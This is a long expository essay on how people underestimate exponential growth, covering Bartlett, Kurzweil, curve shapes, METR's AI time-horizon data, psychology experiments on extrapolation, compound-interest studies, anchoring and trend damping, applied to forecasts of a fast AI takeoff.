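# Why people expect gradual change, and what this means for judging a sudden AI takeoff

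## Shapes of growth and the claim about human intuition

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that people will be late to notice a fast rise in AI capability because human intuition extends the recent past in a straight line. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and they disagree about how quickly that period would pass. They base their argument on psychology experiments in which people guess too low when they extend a fast-growing series, and they apply that result to a technology whose future course nobody has seen.

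O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give a typical recent version of the claim. They write that people tend to predict linear change, so society and policymakers risk underestimating how rapid and disruptive AI will be. The main figure they cite is that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. That is more than a threefold increase each year and a thousandfold increase within six years, though they add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise write that humans are biased toward linear extrapolation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls this habit "exponential blindness".

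### Bartlett and Kurzweil

Both of those papers quote a line that predates the AI debate, the physicist Albert Bartlett's claim that the greatest shortcoming of the human race is "our inability to understand the ...". The line opened a talk that, according to his *Exponential Recollections*, he first gave on September 19, 1969, to a society of pre-medical students at the University of Colorado at Boulder. He gave the talk for the 1,500th time some 34 years later.

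Bartlett was alarmed by the growth of his own town, and his talk *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* is about the point at which growth has to stop. In its best-known passage, he puts one bacterium into an empty bottle at 11:00. The number of bacteria doubles every minute and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and only 3 percent full at 11:55, when the problem is still easy to miss. If the bacteria find three more bottles at 11:58, quadrupling their space, all four are full at 12:02. Bartlett warned that steady growth in a finite place soon ends, whereas the warning about AI is that growth will continue past what anyone expects.

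The AI version of the claim is closer to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential view", and blamed the linear view for most long-range forecasts that came out too low. He argued that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks nearly straight and that recent experience dominates memory, so even sophisticated commentators assume the current pace will continue for the next ten or hundred years. His example was the Internet, which quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew by the same factor in the same time, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the public noticed.

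Kurzweil based his claim about intuition on commentators he had met, not on an experiment. One was a Nobel laureate who expected self-replicating nanotechnology to take a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century's worth of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years. With a fixed ten-year doubling time, it would take about 30. His figure requires the doubling time to shrink, which he also believed it did. So although he faulted people for expecting linear rather than exponential growth, his own forecast assumed growth faster than exponential. His data on computing did show the doubling time getting shorter. Speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

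Neither man was talking about a jump. Kurzweil expected a "Singularity", technological change so rapid that it would break the thread of human history, but he insisted that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The change would look like a rupture only to people with our present limits.

### Five shapes of growth

Let x be the growing quantity and t the time in years, and let every example start from x = 1.

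Linear growth adds the same amount, a, each year: x(t) = 1 + at. If a is 1, the quantity reaches 11 after ten years.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period, so the quantity has a fixed doubling time T and follows x(t) = 2^(t/T). Its rate of growth is dx/dt = rx, where r is ln 2 divided by T, so it grows faster as it gets larger, as with compound interest. Bartlett taught people to estimate T by dividing 70 (roughly 100 times ln 2) by the percentage growth per year. Growth of 5 percent a year means a doubling every 14 years, and 7 percent means one every ten. A quantity that doubles every year goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, and the tenth year adds 512, one more than the previous nine years combined.

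Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first and levels off near a ceiling K. Its rate is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). While x is tiny compared with K, the factor (1 − x/K) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the factor and the growth rate both shrink toward zero. An epidemic behaves like this when it runs out of people to infect. For a quantity that starts at 1, the curve is x(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)), and it is steepest at half the ceiling, the inflection point. With a ceiling of 100 and r set so that the quantity initially doubles every year, it passes 50 after about six and a half years and reaches about 91 after ten.

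In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then last 1, 3/4, 9/16 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve through them is x(t) = (1 − t/4)^(−2.41), which is undefined at t = 4.

A real process has to depart from that curve before the fourth year ends. The curve's 21st doubling takes a little over a day and its 41st about five minutes, but experiments, chips and power stations require time and materials that can't keep shrinking to match. The arithmetic doesn't show when the departure would come, and a process that completed only the first ten doublings would still have grown about a thousandfold in under four years. Superexponential growth also need not be this extreme. In Kurzweil's "double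 exponential", the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so doubling times keep getting shorter, but the quantity stays finite at every date.

In a step, the quantity follows a trend b(t) until a date s, and from then on it follows b(t) + J, where J is the size of the jump. The step series in the table below grows by 1 a year, like the linear series, but jumps by an extra 100 in year five.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Superexponential | Step in year 5 |
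|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 28 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 24 | no value | 106 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | no value | 111 |

A large step is usually called a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that delivers as much progress as many years would have brought at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures discontinuities in years of progress at that rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 adds 200 units, or a hundred years of progress. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation classes a jump as moderate if it is worth ten to a hundred years and large if it is worth more.

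The size of a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress, and estimating that rate takes judgment. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then steep, a researcher measuring a jump in 1992 may reasonably use only the trend since 1967, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. The choice of trend can determine whether there is a jump at all. According to AI Impacts, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential progress, but none if one expects a hyperbola, which is a superexponential curve like the one above. The *Great Eastern*, an outsized civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the warships' exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. In the table, the extra 100 in year five equals a hundred years of growth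 for a series that adds 1 a year, but only about two years for a series that doubles yearly, which has already reached 32 by then.

### What early data can settle

At year three the logistic curve is at about 7.5 and the exponential at 8, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year ten the exponential is more than eleven times as high as the logistic.

AI researchers have had this same dispute over a plot of time horizons by METR, a research nonprofit. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, here 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reworked the estimates behind the plot, which METR last updated in May 2026. They criticize how METR converts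 human time into difficulty, but they do not challenge the exponential rise. The estimates do not use the AIs' release dates, so the rise is a pattern in the data and not an assumption of the method.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's data in February 2026 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve ran closer to the points than METR's exponential did, but they concede that the two fits minimize different kinds of error and are not directly comparable, and that data alone can rule out neither shape. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released landed above their curve. He compares the miss to years of official projections that solar power would level off, during which it kept growing.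 He grants that every exponential eventually bends, but not necessarily when someone analyzes it. The new model's result is evidence against a bend in mid-2025, but it doesn't show when the bend will come.

A series of S-curves can also look like an exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effect and each takes off as the previous one flattens, their combined effect keeps growing until the final one levels off. Kurzweil had described computing the same way, from electromechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and concluded that a new technology would always arrive in time. Ge and colleagues see no guarantee of another breakthrough after reasoning models, which are AIs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Growth so far is consistent with both views.

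### Predictable growth and jumps

An exponential is still easy to forecast while it lasts, because it is smooth and its past shows the rule it follows. Someone who underestimates one has the necessary information but uses it badly. Bartlett had his students plot prices on semi-logarithmic paper, where each equal interval up the page means multiplication by ten, so that steady growth formed a straight line they could extend with a ruler. Kurzweil likewise plotted the Internet's growth on both ordinary and logarithmic axes to show that growth that looks sudden on an ordinary axis could have been foreseen on a logarithmic one.

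The linear and step columns of the table are identical up to year five, so plotting them on a different scale would not distinguish them. To predict the step, a forecaster would need to know something from outside the series, for instance that someone was building a new kind of machine and that it was going to work.

Superexponential growth is hard to detect early, even though its doubling times shrink. In the example above, an observer at year two has seen only two complete doublings, the first taking a year and the second nine months, which is very little evidence if the data are noisy. Even someone who had stopped thinking linearly, extrapolating from the first year, would predict 8 for year three and be too low by a factor of three and a half.

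So evidence that people misjudge exponential growth does not by itself show how well they anticipate jumps. A forecaster with perfect intuition for exponential growth would still miss the step in year five, just like everyone else.

### The argument in four premises

The conclusion that people will be late in seeing a fast takeoff depends on all four of the following.

1. People underestimate exponential growth. Bartlett and Kurzweil asserted this from experience, and psychologists can test it.
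2. The people who forecast AI and plan for it underestimate it too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this case from contests in which forecasters guessed too low on AI benchmarks. It does not follow from the first premise, because a professional can use a logarithmic axis.
3. The expectation of gradual change rests on this error. Governance systems do assume gradual, predictable advance, according to the same work, but one can expect gradual change for reasons that have nothing to do with drawing a straight line by eye, such as the history of other technologies.
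4. Takeoff would have a shape that the error hides. A long exponential would qualify, and growth that speeds up would qualify even more. If takeoff came as a jump, a better feel for exponentials would give no earlier warning.

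## How people misjudge exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people underestimate exponential growth. In the best-known experiment, published as *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to guess intuitively what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants answered less than half of that. Across all the series in the study, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to answer less than a tenth of the correct value.

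The error was larger when a series grew faster, and when Wagenaar and Sagaria added a constant to every number, which makes the multiplication harder to see. For example, 103, 107, 120, 155, 248 seems to grow much more slowly than the original series. Neither instruction about exponential growth nor daily experience with growth processes improved the guesses. Economists later used the term "exponential growth bias" for this tendency to underestimate exponential growth by judging it as closer to a straight line than it is.

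### A model with two parameters

A series that follows y = e^(bx), with x in years, grows by a factor of e^b each year. If it doubles yearly, b is about 0.69. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people answered as if the yearly factor were α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a general readiness to name large numbers, which raises the answer by the same factor for slow and fast series. Someone whose α and β both equal 1 gets every answer right.

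In a later summary, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar reported that for most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. For number series, α was 1 or slightly more. Over x years, the model's answer is (α·e^(βb))^x. The shorthand α·e^(βbx) applies α only once, which gives nearly the same result over a few years if α is close to 1.

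A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the perceived yearly factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which compounds to only a fourfold rise over the decade. With β at 0.04, as for graphs, the perceived rise is 32 percent. Raising α to 1.1 while keeping β at 0.2 increases the perceived rise to about tenfold, which is still about a hundred times too low. Even linear growth that adds the starting amount each year would produce an elevenfold rise over the same period.

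The model reproduces people's answers, but it may not describe how they reach them. Schonger and Sele, in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), call models "as-if" when they only try to predict what people will believe or do. There is some evidence that this model also describes how people reach their answers. When participants had to forecast year by year instead of in one leap, they used the same multiplier at every step, and it was too small. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), took this as the most direct evidence that people apply the correct rule with the wrong growth rate.

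The psychologist G. V. Jones disagreed. He proposed that people fit a polynomial to the numbers, which is a curve built from powers of x, such as a straight line or a parabola. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any such curve. The dispute went on for years. In *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, a reply to Jones, Keren (1984) wrote that the underestimation was well documented but the mental computation behind it was less clear.

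The dispute is relevant to what writers on AI mean when they call intuition "linear". Someone who extends a straight line hasn't noticed that the growth compounds. According to Wagenaar, people do notice the compounding but badly underestimate how fast it is.

### Falling series

The two accounts predict different errors for a shrinking series. One example that Timmers and Wagenaar printed runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. It fell by 694 in the last year, so a straight line would take it below zero within another year. Someone who extends straight lines should therefore overestimate the decline, while someone who compounds at too low a rate should underestimate it.

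Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht a booklet of 21 falling series covering 1971 to 1975, which started near 1,000, 25,000 or 625,000. The students had 30 seconds for each series and were not allowed to use formal mathematics. One group predicted the value for 1980, and its answers were far better than those for rising series. The best quarter were essentially correct. For the median participant, β was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on where the series started. Only the worst quarter did as badly as people do on rising series, with β between about 0.2 and 0.3.

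A series that starts at 25,000 and shrinks by 39 percent a year has fallen to about 3,400 by the last number shown, and the correct prediction for 1980 is 278. The fitted values of α and β give a median answer of about 440 and an answer of about 1,090 at the edge of the worst quarter. These are too high by factors of 1.6 and 4, whereas an answer to the pollution problem with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 is too low by a factor of 55. As Timmers and Wagenaar pointed out, most of the errors also go in the direction that rules out straight-line thinking.

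A second group predicted when each series would reach a given level, and did even better. The correct year was always 1980. Even at the edge of the worst quarter, the predictions were 1980, 1982 and 1982 for the three starting sizes.

To explain why the direction of the series matters so much, Timmers and Wagenaar noted that the first five numbers of a falling series already cover most of the distance to the answer, and that the answer can't go below zero. In a rising series, the correct answer is far larger than any number the participant has seen. They suspected that rising series are simply too hard to tell a good judge of growth from a bad one, much as asking people to lift a 1,000-kilogram weight wouldn't show who is strong. In the 1975 data, good and bad extrapolators differed only in α, meaning that the better ones were more willing to give a large number whatever the growth rate.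 If they are right, a β of 0.2 measures how much sensitivity to growth people retain when the task is very hard, rather than a fixed human sensitivity.

In Timmers and Wagenaar's second experiment, 27 students looked at 72 graphs, each showing the beginning of one rising and one falling curve, and judged which curve would reach the edge first. The two curves always reached it at the same time. One started steep and then flattened out, as a shrinking series does, while the other started slowly and then steepened, as a growing series does. The flattening curve fell in half of the graphs and rose in the other half, which were turned upside down. The students picked the flattening curve 67 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that curve rose or fell. They strongly preferred it when the curves were most sharply bent, but showed no preference when the curves were gentlest.

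### More data, lower answers

Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people judge exponential growth better when they see more numbers from a series, which could give them more chances to spot the rule. The participants were 128 psychology students at Leiden. Some saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw five or seven numbers that traced the same curve between the same endpoints. The students had 20 seconds for each problem, and the experimenters mixed in other series to make the range of problems similar to that in their earlier experiments.

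Students gave worse answers when they saw more numbers. Those who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, but still far too low. For the series that runs from 3 to 148, the fitted answers are roughly 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers put the correct value at about 8,100.

The values of α and β show that the students who saw fewer numbers were more willing to name a big number but no more sensitive to growth. The table gives the fitted answer divided by the last number shown, for the slowest and the fastest series in the experiment.

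| Numbers shown | Series growing 2.7-fold a year | Series growing 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Correct factor | 55 | 602 |

The correct factor is eleven times larger for the fast series than for the slow one, yet the answers hardly differ. The students who saw five numbers gave answers about three times the last number in both series.

Watching growth happen instead of reading numbers made little difference. In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers reported three experiments that presented growth as duckweed spreading over a pond. People again underestimated the growth, and again more observations of the same process led to worse predictions.

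O'Neill and colleagues cite a seven-month doubling time for the difficulty of AI tasks, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year, which lies between the slowest and fastest series the students saw in the Leiden experiment. A person with the α and β of the five-number group would perceive this as growth of about a third per year, and would expect a fivefold rise over six years when the trend gives more than a thousandfold. Someone who glances at the numbers and guesses could make an error this large, but the calculation doesn't show how someone who studies AI trends for a living would do.

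### Compound interest

Economists study the same error in people's judgments about money. They usually measure how much of the compounding a person takes into account. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), use a single parameter, which we can call c to keep it apart from Wagenaar's α and β. For an interest rate i over t years, they suppose that a person perceives each dollar as growing to

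(1 + c·i)^t + (1 − c)·i·t.

When c is 1, the second term vanishes and the person compounds fully. When c is 0, the formula becomes 1 + i·t, which is simple interest, so the person adds up the yearly interest but ignores the interest on that interest. For example, $100 at 10 percent a year grows to $673 in 20 years. A person with a c of 0.5 expects $365, and one with a c of 0 expects $300.

This error is milder than the one in Wagenaar's experiments. Someone who ignores compounding completely still expects twice as much interest when the rate doubles, whereas the Leiden students barely responded to the growth rate. A β of 0.2 with α at 1 turns the same $100 into only $146, less than half of what simple interest gives. For the quantity that doubles ten times, a c of 0 gives 11 and a c of one half gives about 63, while the β of 0.2 gives 4.

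Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in a sample representative of the US population and paid participants for accuracy. They estimated that about a third of participants were fully biased, meaning they took no account of compounding. Showing participants a simple graph didn't reduce the bias. More biased participants also had fewer assets.

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported a similar link in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). They used a US household survey that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly installments. Respondents estimated the total they would repay, and then the interest rate that total implied. Someone who says $1,200 will often say 20 percent, but the true annual rate is about 35 percent because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Almost everyone guessed too low. The households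 with the largest errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for many other household characteristics. They found little sign that their measure was just a stand-in for general financial sophistication.

The furniture question is an imperfect test of how people judge exponential growth, because a person can get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks with every payment rather than by misjudging compounding. Levy and Tasoff's measure is more direct.

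In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer describe such errors as harmful to people's finances. That is plausible, because someone who underestimates compounding will see less reason to save and less danger in debt. But the surveys show only that the bias is correlated with low savings. Saving may also reduce the bias, since people with savings see compound interest at work and may learn from it.

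In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), Craig McKenzie and Michael Liersch asked people how much money an account would hold after up to 40 years of regular deposits. With $400 a month at 10 percent a year, compounded monthly, the account holds about $82,000 after ten years, $304,000 after 20 and $2.5 million after 40. Most people expected the balance to grow in nearly a straight line. Continuing the first ten years in a straight line gives $328,000 after 40 years, about an eighth of the correct amount.

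The same mistake makes people underestimate how much money they lose by waiting to save. A saver who starts 20 years late makes half as many deposits but ends up with only 12 percent as much money. McKenzie and Liersch found that people became more motivated to save after seeing how savings grow exponentially.

### How much depends on the early studies

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hamann (2022) reviewed a seminal study of how people misjudge exponential growth and judged it "seriously flawed". Researchers nonetheless cite the study increasingly often. Hamann considers it an example of how easily even experienced and well-meaning researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. He urges researchers to read what they cite critically, so that they catch errors quickly instead of repeating them for decades. As his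 title suggests, a flawed study can still reach the right conclusion, but that conclusion then needs support from other evidence.

The early experiments have other design weaknesses. The Utrecht and Leiden participants were students who had 20 or 30 seconds per problem. The Utrecht students received a fee for taking part, with no reward for accuracy. Even the slowest series at Leiden grew by 172 percent a year, so participants had little everyday experience to draw on, and some may have thought that a pollution index couldn't rise from 148 to 22,000 in five years.

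The Leiden experiment also contains a slip. Students who saw five yearly numbers had to say what the value would be after "another" five years. Taken literally, that means the tenth value of the series, about 22,000 for the slowest-growing series, but Wagenaar and Timmers' formulas treat the answer as the ninth value, about 8,100. The slip makes the students look better than they were, so the finding that they guessed too low still holds, but the values of α and β are less exact than their two decimal places suggest.

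Repeating the same kind of experiment would not remove these doubts. Keren's support for the original finding also isn't very independent, because by 1984 he worked at the Dutch institute where Wagenaar had worked and had adopted Wagenaar's model.

The studies of money are more useful because they have so little in common with the early experiments. Levy and Tasoff tested the general population instead of students, rewarded correct answers and used ordinary interest rates. McKenzie and Liersch asked about a familiar kind of account. Without any of the experiments from the 1970s, these two studies would still show that people underestimate exponential growth, but we would lose the evidence for the most extreme errors, in particular the claim that people account for only a fifth of the exponent or less. The direction of the bias is therefore well established, but its usual size is much less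 certain.

### When the error shrinks or reverses

The further ahead people have to look, the larger their error. A person who ignores compounding makes no mistake in the first period, because there is no interest on interest yet. At 5 percent a year, they expect growth of 25 percent over five years when the true figure is 28 percent, which is a small error. Over 40 years, they expect the quantity to triple, but it grows sevenfold. When growth is faster, the error becomes large sooner, within a few years for a quantity that doubles annually.

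People also differ a great deal. About a quarter of the Utrecht students got falling series right by intuition alone, and two thirds of Levy and Tasoff's sample took at least some account of compounding. Education does not reliably prevent the bias, since Schonger and Sele found it in highly educated people who already knew about it.

People sometimes expect too much change rather than too little. The slowest of the Utrecht series began near 1,000 and fell by about 10 percent a year. The correct prediction for 1980 was 407, but the fitted median answer is about 340. The model allows for this because α doesn't depend on the growth rate. In a fast series, the neglected part of the exponent has a much larger effect than α, but in a slow series α can matter more. With the values from the five-number group at Leiden, the formula would also predict overestimates for rising series that grow by less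 than about 24 percent a year. Nobody in that experiment saw a series nearly that slow, so this is only an extrapolation.

People can also overestimate growth when it stops. The experimenters ruled this out by telling the Leiden students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited" and the Utrecht students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, so the exponential answer was correct by definition. Outside the laboratory, most growth eventually runs into a limit, and Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve may then be the better long-run model. Someone who expects growth to level off will give a lower number than the exponential model does, without misjudging anything. A low forecast of AI progress could likewise come from a poor feel for compounding or from a belief that growth will slow, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

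## Why estimates stay close to the recent past

A low forecast can come from a poor feel for compounding, a belief that growth will slow, a mistake in arithmetic, or staying too close to a familiar number. Each cause would produce a different pattern of errors on straight-line trends, on flattening curves, and among people with calculators. The cause also affects who makes the error, since a professional AI forecaster can leave the arithmetic to a spreadsheet but still has to choose the inputs.

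### Anchoring and adjustment

Anchoring means starting an estimate from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in reverse order. The median guess was 512 for the first group and 2,250 for the second, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

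Five seconds is enough for only a few multiplications. The product of the first four numbers is 24 in the rising sequence and 1,680 in the falling one, so students who multiplied from the left and then guessed the rest started from very different values. Both groups adjusted upward, but their median estimates were still too low, by a factor of 79 for the rising sequence and 18 for the falling one.

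An anchor can influence people's estimates even when it obviously has nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

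A forecaster has several possible anchors. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 1 in year zero to 32 in year five, and someone has to guess its value in year ten. They could start from the present level, 32, or from 112, which they get by adding the latest yearly increase of 16 for five more years. The correct answer is 1,024, so they would have to adjust either number upward by a lot. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, mention another possible anchor, the average of the whole series, which is only 10.5 here.

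When a trend follows a straight line, the forecasting error depends on the anchor. Someone who starts from the present level and adjusts too little will forecast too low when the line rises and too high when it falls. Starting from the latest increase leads to no systematic error, because the next increase is the same size.

### A preference for straight lines

Low estimates could also come from a learned expectation that one thing rises in proportion to another. Psychologists study this in function-learning experiments. A participant sees a horizontal bar, sets the height of a vertical bar, then sees the correct height, and gradually learns the rule that connects the two. People's first guesses fit a rising straight line. They learn rules of that shape fastest, falling lines more slowly, and U-shaped curves more slowly still. According to Harvey and Reimers, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer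 argued in 1974 that this order matches how common the shapes are in everyday life.

The preference also appeared in an experiment that passed a rule from person to person. 288 psychology students in Louisiana formed 32 chains of nine. Each student learned from 50 pairs of bars and then took a test without feedback, and their answers became the next student's training material. The chains began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Twenty-eight chains settled on a rising straight line, usually within a few students. Three settled on a falling line, and one had not settled by the end.

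Probability theory explains why such a chain reveals what its members expected beforehand. Suppose every learner gives each possible rule h a prior probability p(h). After seeing data d, the learner picks a rule with probability p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h)·p(h). If one learner's rule follows the distribution p(h), then the data they pass on follow the matching distribution p(d). The next learner's rule then has the distribution

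Σ p(h|d)·p(d) = p(h), with the sum running over all possible data d.

When each student learns from the one before, a chain that starts at their shared prior stays there. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else ends up there too, because every student adds the same bias while information about the original rule gradually disappears.

The students in the chains saw one pair of bars at a time and had to remember them. People rely less on straight lines when they can see a whole curve. Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, describes an experiment he ran with Lorenzo Ciccione in which people saw the left part of a graph and placed a dot where it should continue. The graphs were straight, bent, quadratic or wave-shaped, but all had the same slope at their right-hand edge. Participants adapted their answers to the shape rather than simply continuing that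 slope, much like a statistical model that picks the most likely curve from a short list. So the preference for straight lines seems to be a starting assumption that people give up when the evidence is clear.

### Trend damping

People often extend even a straight trend too flatly, a tendency researchers call trend damping. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 18 series to 350 MBA students. Compared with a standard regression, the students' forecasts were too low for rising trends and too high for falling ones. A misunderstanding of compounding can't explain this, because a straight line doesn't compound.

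Anchoring on the last data point would explain why people forecast less change than a trend implies, which is called damping, but Harvey and Reimers tested two other explanations. People might shift their forecasts toward the average of the trends they have seen in the same session, in which case the experiment itself would cause the damping. Or they might have adapted to a world in which growth usually slows.

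In one of their experiments, 299 British participants saw 50 noisy points along a straight line, presented as a company's sales, and predicted the next eight. The most accurate participants earned a bonus. Participants drew the steep lines too flat, as expected, but they drew the shallowest lines too steep. Starting from the last point and moving too little can't explain the second error, because it would make the shallowest lines too flat as well. People also predicted a steeper rise for the same line when the other lines in the session were steep.

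Harvey and Reimers then had each participant forecast from only one series, so that other series could not influence the forecast. In the 965 sets of answers they analyzed, forecasts were too flat for straight lines and accelerating curves, and slightly too steep for flattening curves. Damping therefore does not come only from seeing other series in the same session.

Anchoring is harder to rule out than these results suggest. Someone who anchors on the latest increase and keeps adding it to a flattening curve will also overshoot, because later increases are smaller. This explanation doesn't work for the shallow straight lines, but participants saw those among steeper ones, which could have pulled their answers up. Anchoring could cover every case if people sometimes adjust too much, but Harvey and Reimers object that such a theory would predict nothing unless it also specified when they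 do. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, still explain damping by anchoring, with the average of recent values as the anchor. In a rising series that average is below the last point, so forecasts based on it are too low. This anchor alone doesn't explain why anyone would draw a shallow line too steep.

Harvey and Reimers favor the explanation that people damp trends, or expect them to weaken, because they have adapted to seeing many trends slow. Populations, tumors and the spread of new technologies tend to follow S-curves, in which growth eventually levels off. Lawrence and Makridakis had earlier written that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense". Gardner and McKenzie found that flattening the trend improved longer-range forecasts in a comparison on 1,001 real series, and a later competition with 3,003 series confirmed it. Damping counts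 as an error in the laboratory because the experimenters make their trends continue. On this view, damping is usually sensible but leads people to underestimate growth that lasts longer than usual.

If experience sets the expected trend, people who have lived with faster growth should damp trends less in their forecasts. Consistent with this, Keren (cited by Harvey and Reimers) found that Canadians and Israelis both underestimated future food prices, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, underestimated them much less. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

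The adaptation account has a gap, because nobody in these experiments measured the trends that people normally encounter. Harvey and Reimers infer the usual trend from the slope at which forecasts change from too flat to too steep. They measure that slope in pixels on a screen, but the same sales figures would look steeper or shallower on a different axis. Harvey and Reimers also leave open whether people have one general expectation about growth or separate ones for different subjects. If people have one general expectation, experience of slow-growing things would make them flatten their forecasts for a fast-growing technology, even one they knew well.

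### Graphs and noise

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots by pointing or by naming a number. The researchers varied the vertical scale and how widely the points scattered around the curve. People extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, so not everyone damps them as much as Harvey and Reimers's participants did. They consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy but, according to Dehaene, perceived it properly when there was no noise.

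Ciccione and colleagues reproduced the errors with a model observer that sometimes mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve. This partly revives Jones's idea that people fit polynomials to exponential data. In the series that doubles from 1 to 32, a parabola through the last three values, 8, 16 and 32, reaches 232 in year ten. That is about twice the straight-line estimate but less than a quarter of the correct value, 1,024. People can therefore notice that growth is accelerating and still greatly underestimate it.

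If people combine what they see with what they already expect, they should rely more on their expectations when the data are noisy. Consistent with this, Harvey and Reimers found that noise generally made people flatten steep trends more and exaggerate shallow ones more.

The choice of axis also affects how much people underestimate growth. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30 (*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 2021). Cases grew by an average of 31 to 38 percent a day, depending on the virus, and the correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. People underestimated most when the vertical axis was linear and ran up to 10,000, which would leave room for a country with a larger outbreak but confines the first 20 days of growth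 to the bottom tenth of the graph.

The height of a logarithmic axis made no difference to the answers. With this axis, answers were close to correct for the slowest virus, but for the three fastest viruses it was generally no better than a linear axis that fitted the data. Daily growth was slowing throughout, so anyone who extended the logarithmic curve in a straight line would have given too high an estimate. The participants' estimates were not too high, which suggests that they flattened the trend even on a logarithmic axis.

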